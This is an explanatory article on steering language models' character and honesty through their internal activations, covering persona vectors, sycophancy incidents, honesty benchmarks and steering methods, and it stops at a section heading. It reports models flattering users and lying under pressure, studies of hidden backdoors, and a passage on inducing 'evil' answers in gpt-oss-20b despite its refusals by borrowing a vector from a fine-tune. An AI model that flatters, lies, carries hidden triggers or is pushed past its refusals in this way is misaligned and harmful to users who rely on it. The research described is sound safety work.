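# Adjusting an AI model's character and honesty from the inside, and what this can guarantee

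## What it means to adjust a model from the inside

Adjusting a language model from the inside means changing the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a reply, to change how it behaves. Most efforts to shape a chatbot instead change the instructions at the start of a conversation or the examples and rewards used in training. Since about 2023, researchers have found that some traits, such as flattery and truthfulness, are associated with recognisable patterns in those intermediate numbers, and that pushing the numbers along such a pattern can strengthen or weaken the trait. Developers mainly hope the technique will keep an assistant in character and make it more honest.

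### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It writes a reply by adding each new token to the text and then predicting another. Most large models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list, along with the lists for earlier tokens, to compute new numbers, which it adds to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

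The running list is called the residual stream, and this view of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so what an early layer writes can still reach a late one. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced this directly and found that some layers wrote information into small regions of the stream and later layers read it out. Changes made from outside carry forward in the same way, so if someone alters the stream halfway through the model, every later layer works from the altered version.

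An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. The list's length is fixed for a given model. In GPT-2-XL it has 1,600 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered this model, which is small by today's standards, and others in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

### Directions and projections, with small numbers

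The arithmetic in 1,600 dimensions is the same as in two, which are easier to picture. For example, an activation might be h = (2, 1), and the direction associated with flattery might be v = (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which simplifies the calculations.

The projection of h on v measures how far the activation lies along the flattery direction. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 units of flattery.

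Adding v to the activation gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3.0. This is the simplest form of steering, and v is the steering vector. The steering strength is the number we multiply v by before adding it. At a strength of 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its projection becomes 5.0.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) lists two ways to "remove" v from an activation. The first is to subtract v, which gives (1.4, 0.2) and leaves a projection of 1.0. The second is to project v out, which means subtracting as much of v as the activation contains. Here that is 2.0 times v, or (1.2, 1.6), so the result is (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of zero. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, so one that held only 0.3 units of flattery ends up at −0.7, whereas projecting out always leaves a projection of zero.

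The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to v, and none of these operations changes it. They do change anything the model stores along a direction that is not perpendicular to v. Suppose warmth lies along (1, 0). The original activation had 2 units of warmth, and projecting out flattery leaves 0.8, so more than half of the warmth is lost even though the operation targeted only flattery. Many side effects of steering plausibly arise from this kind of overlap between directions.

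### Why a concept might have a direction at all

All of this assumes that traits and concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. An activation would then lie some distance along each of thousands of directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. If that is right, adding a concept's vector strengthens the concept, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

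*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all of a model's features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single direction makes an activation steadily more like Tuesday. Many examples support the weak form, including sentiment, refusal, sycophancy (flattery and over-agreement) and truthfulness. But the weak form is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't guarantee that there is one for another feature or in another model.

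An example from the survey shows how much results can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to recover the board position. Probes that classified stones as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" were 99% accurate. The activations already contained the information, but the researchers had not at first thought to look for it in those terms.

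Whether honesty has a direction can be answered only for a particular model, layer and set of examples of honesty. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering can work without the hypothesis holding everywhere, as long as the representation is close enough to linear at the point of intervention for the effect to be predictable. That seems fair, but whoever uses the direction still has to show that this condition is met.

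### Three ways to shape behaviour

Ostermann and colleagues picture a model's behaviour as a path across a landscape. Prompting changes where the path starts, training reshapes the ground, and steering deflects the path on the way.

Prompting changes only the model's input, so anyone who can send the model text can do it. The company running a chatbot also controls the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually never see. Prompting takes little effort and is easy to undo, but small changes in wording can sometimes have alarmingly large effects. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began posting offensive material on the social network X. A statement from its account, quoted in Willison (2025), attributed the posts to three lines of instructions, including one that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the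 chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the faulty update ran for 16 hours.

Training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. It requires training data, computing power, and permission to update the weights, either directly or through a provider's fine-tuning service. The change applies in every conversation, is hard to reverse, and can damage the model's existing abilities.

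A program can change a model's activations by intervening in the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. This requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and write the model's internals. Developers have this access, as does anyone running a model whose weights are public, but customers who reach a closed model through an interface do not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering, which adds a vector to the activations, usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation. Steering also stops as soon as the program stops adding the vector.

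Opinions differ on how dependable the result is. Ostermann and colleagues, reviewing the literature, rate steering with contrasting prompts as generally reliable and prompting as mixed, though they call their ratings indicative. Lambert is less positive in *An Introduction to Character Training*. In experiments Lambert co-authored, researchers tried to talk models out of an assigned character. Characters set by system prompts broke easily, steering worked unevenly across models, and characters trained into the weights held up best.

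The categories also overlap. Zou and colleagues trained small additions to a model's weights so that its activations without steering would match those that steering would have produced. This method requires white-box access only during training, which makes it attractive for a product with many users.

### When a chatbot's character changes by accident

Developers want finer control partly because the usual tools have had effects they didn't expect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number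 of users. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Within days the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm and then restored the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

The second case is perhaps more instructive for anyone who trains models. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT and rewarded its models in training for playing it well. The reward favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them.

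OpenAI repaired both cases with prompts, a rollback and changes to training, so neither proves that steering would have worked better. But they show how imprecise those tools can be. A reward meant for one personality also affected the others, and a prompt patch suppressed the behavior without fixing its cause. With a reliable direction for flattery, developers could in principle measure flattery as well as adjust it, and see the projection rise before users began to complain.

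### Consistency, honesty and accuracy

A model is consistent if it shows the same character across different phrasings, topics and lengths of conversation. This is similar to what Ostermann and colleagues call reliability, or stable behaviour under repeated trials and varied inputs. A consistent model can still have bad character, for example if it flatters everyone in every conversation. For most chatbots, the character is the helpful assistant, a default persona that developers train into the model after it has learned to predict text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that this training ties models only loosely to the persona, and that some conversations cause them to move away from it, which is called persona drift.

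Honesty and accuracy are separate matters. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous", which amounts to calling them dishonest as well as too supportive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, defines honesty and accuracy precisely enough to measure them. A model is honest when its statement matches its belief, and accurate when its belief matches the facts. A lie also requires an intention to mislead, which the test builds into its scenarios instead of checking for it case by case.

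Ren and colleagues count a model's answer to a neutral question as a belief if the model keeps giving the same answer to repeated and related questions. They leave aside the philosophical question of whether models really have beliefs.

One of their facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model might say the rate was above 5% when asked directly, but write "below 5%" when a user wants a flattering press release for the government. That model has an accurate belief but lies about it. A second model that sincerely believes the rate was below 5%, and says so to everyone, is honest but wrong. A third might believe the rate was below 5%, try to mislead people by saying it was above 5%, and so happen to state the truth. A test that only checks answers against the facts would fail the honest model and pass the third.

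Developers can mistake a better-informed model for a more honest one. Across 27 models, all now old, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A correlation across different companies' models cannot isolate the cause, but it is good reason not to expect models to become more honest just by learning more.

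### A short history

The early experiments used models that are now long out of date. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL mention weddings more than 90% of the time, up from about 2%. Later that year Zou and colleagues gathered methods for reading and changing activation patterns under the name representation engineering, with honesty as their main example. In 2024 contrastive activation addition made the vectors more robust by averaging the difference over many pairs of examples. The same year Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of its model Claude in which researchers had turned up a single internal feature, and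 which, as Lambert recalls, kept identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Work on character followed in 2025, when researchers extracted "persona vectors" for traits from little more than a written description of each. In January 2026 Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles in three open models and found that the roles varied mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant.

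## Finding the internal direction that goes with a trait

Researchers usually find a trait's direction by having a model show the trait and then its opposite, recording the activations in both cases, and subtracting one average from the other. For a character trait, they call the result a persona vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an inventory they believe is the broadest so far. Variants of this subtraction produce honesty directions and the Assistant Axis, which separates a model's default persona from other roles.

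### From a description to a vector

The procedure starts with a written description of the trait's high and low ends. Zeng and colleagues describe a sycophantic model as one that defers to users and agrees with them regardless of the evidence, and its opposite as one that keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully. The low end needs as much care as the high end because the vector points from the low end to the high end. If the low end were rudeness, the vector would include a lot of ordinary politeness.

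The researcher uses the description to write two system prompts, one telling the model to show the trait and one telling it not to. The researcher also needs questions that give the trait a chance to appear. Zeng and colleagues used 40 per trait. One of their sycophancy questions invites the model to agree that social media has made society shallower. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, so the subject matter should largely cancel out in the subtraction.

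Sampling the model's own answers keeps the activations close to those it has in normal use, but other texts can work better. In one case, GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by reducing how often it got stuck in loops. Astra built a direction for looping from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) reports that this direction was substantially more effective than one built from the small model's real outputs. This may be because the synthetic pairs differed in little except repetition. Looping is much simpler than a character trait, though, so the result may not carry over.

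Models don't always follow the system prompt, so the next step is to filter their answers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses two LLM judges, one to score whether an answer shows the trait and the other to score whether it is coherent. The researcher can then drop answers that fail either test.

The researcher then runs the remaining answers through the model and records the activations at each layer. For each answer, the researcher averages the activations over the answer's tokens, leaving out the prompt. The mean of these averages over the answers that show the trait is m⁺, and the mean over those that don't is m⁻. The persona vector for each layer is v = m⁺ − m⁻.

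Averaging over the tokens of an answer gives each token equal weight, which obscures differences between them. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and found strong changes at some tokens and hardly any at others.

Every layer yields its own vector, so the last step is to choose a layer. Zeng and colleagues added each vector to the model at its own layer while the model answered questions, and had an LLM judge score the answers for the trait from 0 to 100. They tried five layers at six strengths, including zero, for a total of 30 combinations per trait. On a single GPU, this took about 10 hours per trait for Qwen3-8B and nearly 13 for gpt-oss-20b. The best layers were in the middle or later part of both models, but the most frequent best layer was 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a layer number from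 one model is not much use in another.

### Flattery with invented numbers

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and gives three answers under each prompt. Its first flattering answer has three tokens, with activations (2, 7), (5, 5) and (5, 6), which average to (4, 6). The same averaging gives one activation for each of the other answers.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean |
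|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter the user | (4, 6) | (3, 5) | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Be candid | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The difference between the means is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. The flattering answers have projections of 7.2, 5.8 and 6.2 on this direction, and the candid ones have projections of 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8, so the direction separates the two groups cleanly.

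Suppose a fourth answer doesn't flatter, despite the instruction, and its activation is (1, 1), the same as the candid mean. If the researcher leaves that answer in, the flattering mean falls to (3.25, 4) and the difference becomes (2.25, 3). This vector is a quarter shorter but points the same way, so the mistake does little harm. A refusal could do more. If the fourth answer were a refusal with an activation of (8, 1), the difference would be (4, 3), and the direction would change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). Steering along it would add some refusal as well as flattery.

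### Means, probes and learned vectors

The difference of means is easy to justify. Adding that difference, (3, 4), to the average candid activation gives exactly the average flattering activation. The method has no settings to tune, and anyone can check the calculation.

A common alternative is to train a probe and use its weights as the direction. A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a flattering answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the examples' correct labels.

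A probe's weights often point in a different direction from the difference of means, because the probe gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. Suppose both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, in which the two entries vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. The best probe then divides each entry of the difference by its variance. This turns (3, 4) into (0.75, 4), which points almost entirely along the second entry.

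This makes the probe a better detector, but the best direction for detecting a trait may not be the best one for changing it. A probe can use any reliable cue, including one that the model's later layers don't use. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Steering along a probe direction built from six questions worked no better than steering along random directions, although similar probes had detected such backdoors well in earlier work by Anthropic. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. Backdoors are probably harder to find than flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers.

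Researchers can also optimise the vector directly instead of comparing averages. Gradient descent adjusts the vector in small steps until adding it makes the desired answers more likely. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that vectors found this way steer better than differences of means and damage answer quality less.

Two of Hewitt's own experiments also give a reason to be careful with steering vectors, because the results don't fit the linear representation hypothesis. In one, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. In the other, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

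Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary persona vectors behave this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But it would be rash to test a flattery vector at one strength and then use it at another.

### Dictionaries and the 512-concept study

Unlike the methods described so far, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of the trait. It is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction. Anthropic compares how neurons combine into features to how letters combine into words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from such a dictionary.

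A dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, and the same dictionary can be used for many traits. Researchers can also use it to clean up a vector made by another method, by breaking the vector into features and removing those unrelated to the trait. But training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and it may contain no single feature for the trait. Where labelled examples are available, methods that use them have often done better, so a dictionary is rarely the obvious place to start for a known trait like flattery.

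In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead looked for 512 concepts chosen in advance, including fears, moods, places, types of experts and famous people. According to Neuroscience News' *Ghost in the Machine*, Radhakrishnan compared dictionary-style searches to fishing with a big net, and the new method to using bait for one species.

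For each concept, a recursive feature machine learned to distinguish activations from about 100 related prompts from those of 100 unrelated ones. This algorithm fits a nonlinear predictor, finds the directions in activation space that most affect its predictions, gives those directions more weight, and fits the predictor again. Although the predictor is nonlinear, the algorithm produces an ordinary direction that a program can add to the activations.

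The study found that larger models were easier to steer and that directions carried over from one language to another. Its concept directions also detected misaligned content better than LLM judges did. Prompts about conspiracies differ from other prompts in both topic and attitude, so the method could easily have found a direction for the topic alone. One example suggests that the "conspiracy theorist" direction also captures attitude. When the researchers strengthened it, a model asked about the origins of a famous photograph of the Earth replied in the tone of a conspiracy theorist.

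### Single neurons

Researchers can also take a direction straight from the model's weights. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called the MLP. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two projections of the incoming activation x, after passing one of them through a function σ that works as a gate:

a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector, w_down, by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. This is the same operation as steering, except that the context sets the strength. As *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) explains, a strongly active neuron responds to roughly one input direction when a is positive and to a different one when a is negative. It adds w_down in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so it can be treated as two features.

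Most researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons years ago, largely because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisit that decision by looking at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

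Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached a similar view the same month. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. They also report that a neuron for Colorado has a rare second use for tornadoes, so a short description can miss part of what a neuron does.

The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses neurons in open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of it, and an interpretation of its output vector. Choosing neurons this way requires no training or labeled examples.

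The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. More surprisingly, their outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. This makes neurons a reasonable first thing to try when good examples of a trait are hard to get.

The same post compares the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. It also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

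The Neuron Persona Library, a website, gives an idea of how much one neuron can do. Its *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports how the model answered "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. The model said it was someone or something other than an AI (for example, "I am a smallpox virus") in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or just under 4%.

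The library used only that one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human has checked its labels. The pushes were also very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, with weaker ones used only if the reply was incoherent. The published method includes no pushes of the same size along random directions, so some of the 34,220 personas may come mostly from the size of the push rather than the particular neuron.

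### When the vector picks up something else

Two sets of answers that differ in flattery usually differ in other ways too. Flattering answers may be warmer or longer, or contain more exclamation marks, and a difference of means includes all of these differences.

In the example with invented numbers, suppose the first entry of each activation represents warmth. The flattering answers average 4 on warmth and the candid ones average 1, so the vector (3, 4) contains three units of warmth. If the researcher had kept the same flattering answers but told the model to be warm as well as candid in the others, the candid mean might have been (4, 1). The difference would then have been (0, 4), which contains no warmth.

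Projecting some warm but candid answers onto the original direction can show whether it mixes warmth with flattery. An answer of this kind with an activation of (4, 1) has a projection of 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2, compared with an average of 1.4 for the plain candid answers. A monitor based on this direction would therefore score a warm but candid answer as partly flattering.

The instructions can also affect the vector. Leaving out the prompt's tokens removes the activations for the words "flatter the user", but the activations for later tokens can still depend on those words while they remain in the context. The vector may then partly represent something like "following an unusual instruction". To reduce this, a researcher can word the two prompts as similarly as possible, use several versions of each, and record the activations again with the system prompts removed.

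It is unclear how much of a typical persona vector is this kind of contamination. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares nine extraction methods, and shortcuts based on wording are among the explanations it examines.

### Traits a model already shows, and traits it refuses to show

Extraction can also fail because the model won't produce the examples, or because it shows the trait all the time. To separate these cases, Zeng and colleagues' audit, published in July 2026, classifies traits as natural, steerable or intractable. A trait is natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if the score starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. It is intractable if the score starts below 70 and rises by less than 10, or if the model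 produces no usable examples.

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

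Sycophancy was easy to amplify by steering in both models, and it was among the five traits that moved most in gpt-oss-20b. Exaggeration moved the most in both models. Trustworthiness, which Zeng and colleagues define partly as honesty, was natural in both. They conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training, and that steering mainly brings out departures from those norms.

The clinician traits support the claim about defaults. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked 7 of the 17 traits as desirable and the other 10 as undesirable. All six traits that were natural in both models had been marked desirable. None of the undesirable traits, such as reassuring a patient too early, was natural in either model.

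The part about steering is weaker because the scale has a ceiling. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, however good its vector is. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative strengths, so a "natural" trait might be easy to reduce, and a developer worried about misuse would most want to know whether it is. The label "intractable" is also rough. The gain is averaged over the layers tested, so a vector that adds 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the others scores 8, below the 10-point cutoff. Changing the cutoff to 5 or 15 moved up to 10 traits per model into a different category.

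Another problem is that the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was one of the two models under test. Its scores followed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a separate model, but that doesn't rule out bias when it grades its own answers.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of vectors for the general traits. Both traits were expressed in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 both fell by more than 20 points from the level each reached alone. In all 40, both traits were steerable individually. Two vectors that work well separately may therefore fail when combined, so a developer who wants less flattery and more humour has to test the two together.

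The audit includes a quicker first step for anyone planning to extract many vectors. Scoring a model's unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions predicted the full label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is built in, because the unsteered score is also part of the label's definition. But this step takes one run without steering instead of the 30 combinations, and it wrongly ruled out a steerable trait only once.

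Zeng and colleagues could not compute a direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers when that word appeared in the system prompt, which left nothing to average. They turned instead to AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public version of the same model fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 56 out of 100 for evil under the evil prompt and 4 under the opposite prompt. The scores under the evil prompt had a standard deviation of 41, so those answers probably included both very evil and harmless ones, a mix that filtering would help with.

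They then added the vector from this version to the original gpt-oss-20b. At the best layer and highest strength, the original model's answers had an average evil score of 62. A model's refusal to demonstrate a trait therefore doesn't prove that the trait can't be induced, at least by someone who has the weights and a related model that refuses less.

In the cases where the model still refused, it began reasoning towards a harmful answer, recognised this in its written reasoning, and stopped. Zeng and colleagues ran no random-direction control for this or any other trait, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from the vector's direction and how much from its size. It seems unlikely, though, that a meaningless vector would make a model give evil advice about a neighbour's lost wallet, one of the test questions.

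## Changing activations while the model runs

Once a researcher has a direction for a trait, a short program can add it to the model's activations, or remove it from them, during every reply. The simplest versions of these two basic operations treat every token and input alike, and several papers from 2026 try to improve on this.

### Adding and removing a direction

To add a steering vector v at every token, the program replaces each activation h with

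h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Take the flattery direction v = (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 5, and a reply with two tokens whose activations are (1, 2) and (5, 0). The program adds (3, 4) to both, which gives (4, 6) and (8, 4). Their projections on v rise from 2.2 and 3.0 to 7.2 and 8.0. Both go up by exactly 5, so the gap between the tokens stays at 0.8.

Removing the direction means projecting it out, which in symbols is

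h′ = h − (h · v)v

This formula works only if v has length 1. In the same reply, (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24) and (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4). Both projections onto v are now zero, so the tokens no longer differ along v.

Removing a direction doesn't require choosing a strength, but it can't raise a trait's projection above zero, and zero isn't always neutral. In the earlier flattery example, candid answers had an average projection of 1.4, so removing the direction would take even a candid answer below its usual level. Activation capping, a method for keeping a model in its assistant character, avoids this by changing an activation only when its projection falls outside a set range.

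*The Steerable Self* compares these operations on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in small Llama models. Addition gave the most consistent response in both directions and raised judges' scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither removal nor steering with probes worked reliably.

### Strength, layer and tokens

A strength of 5 means little by itself, because its effect depends on how long v is and how large the activations are. One solution is to leave v as the raw difference of means, so that a strength of 1 moves the average low-trait activation to the average high-trait one. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to control personality. Even on this scale, traits respond very differently. At strengths of 0, 1 and 2, the score for nervousness was 13, 46 and 97 out of 100, while the score for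 self-interest was 8, 13 and 21.

Another solution, used in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), is to give v a length of 1 and scale the push in proportion to the activation's length. With a factor of 0.2, an activation of length 10 moves by 2 units, and one of length 50 moves by 10. This makes settings easier to compare across layers and models, whose activations can differ greatly in size.

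A researcher can also measure strength against the normal spread of projections. In the flattery example, the candid answers' projections have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so adding the full difference of means, which has length 5, would move a candid answer by more than eight standard deviations. That may be far outside anything the later layers normally receive, and a researcher could not tell this from the raw strength of 1.

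Whatever the scale, someone has to find the usable range of strengths by trial. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) sets the minimum at the lowest strength that produces a statistically significant change in the trait. It sets the maximum at the strength that shifts the trait most before benchmark scores fall by 25% or perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rises by 50%. Those limits are generous for a product, and loss of ability needs separate testing. The range also has to be found for each trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction for autonomy remained usable at a strength of 3, but that no single multiplier worked for every trait.

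To choose a layer without steering at every candidate, Hoppe and colleagues use a cheaper measure, the Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between two groups' projections with the spread within each group:

F = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

In the flattery example, the means are 6.4 and 1.4 and both variances are about 0.35, so F is 25 / 0.7, or about 36. Hoppe and colleagues calculate F for each layer in the middle of the model and steer at the layer where it is highest.

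But as with probes, a direction that detects a trait well may not change it. In the 35B study, two directions at the same layer predicted their traits equally well, but only one changed the model's behaviour. The Fisher ratio is therefore a good way to shortlist layers, but only a steering test can confirm the choice.

Most programs steer every token of the reply, and some also steer the user's question. Heyman and Vandeputte found no substantial difference between these options for persona traits. Some honesty methods steer only tokens that look dishonest.

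### Strengths that imitate a prompt

Because a prompt changes some tokens' activations much more than others, Heyman and Vandeputte let each activation set its own strength:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

For example, with w = (0.5, 0) and b = −1, a token with activation (1, 2) gets a λ of 0 and is left unchanged, while a token with activation (6, 1) gets a λ of 2. Training adjusts w, b and v to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those a successful prompt produces.

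The main comparison covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination in three models. The table gives average trait scores out of 100, with α set so that each method's replies are as coherent as those from prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained constant vector | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
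| All layers, trained constant vectors | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength clearly helps when the program steers only one layer, but when it steers every layer, a constant strength works almost as well on average, and better in the smallest model. Most of the improvement over the standard method comes from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and from using all the layers.

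The comparison also depends on how much incoherence a developer will accept. At a fixed coherence score of 80, the three single-layer methods reach 49.8, 89.0 and 98.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the trained constant vector looks much closer to the best method than it does in the table.

Constant steering may work partly because later layers correct some of its error. At the steered layer, single-layer methods left the activations further from the prompted ones than they would have been without steering, but a few layers later the steered activations were closer than unsteered ones.

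Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. Phi-3-mini followed 62.8% of them using the single-layer method with varying strength, and 72.5% with prompting. Using both raised the figure to 89.8% but made replies slightly less coherent.

### Layers chosen for each input

Changing activations at the same layers for every input can help on one question and hurt on another. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured this on yes/no questions about traits, using the probability of the answer that fits the trait. They tested a standard method that chooses three layers for all inputs. On Aya-Expanse-8B, it made the average result worse for three of six traits. This average excludes questions the model was already at least 99% certain to answer as intended.

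To find the best possible result, the researchers tried all 4,960 combinations of three layers on every question and used the correct answers to pick the best combination. They then trained a small network to choose layers from the prompt alone. Its choices achieved 93% of the best possible gain on Llama-3-8B and 66% on Aya.

A much simpler method did about as well as the network. It predicts whether "yes" or "no" fits the trait, then uses one of two fixed sets of layers. With three layers steered, the network beat this method in only 4 of 24 comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to push towards, and an ordinary conversation rarely offers such a simple choice. The experiment gives good evidence that one set of layers doesn't suit every input, but little evidence about whether choosing layers for each input would improve a chatbot's open-ended replies.

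### Using a subspace to clean the vector

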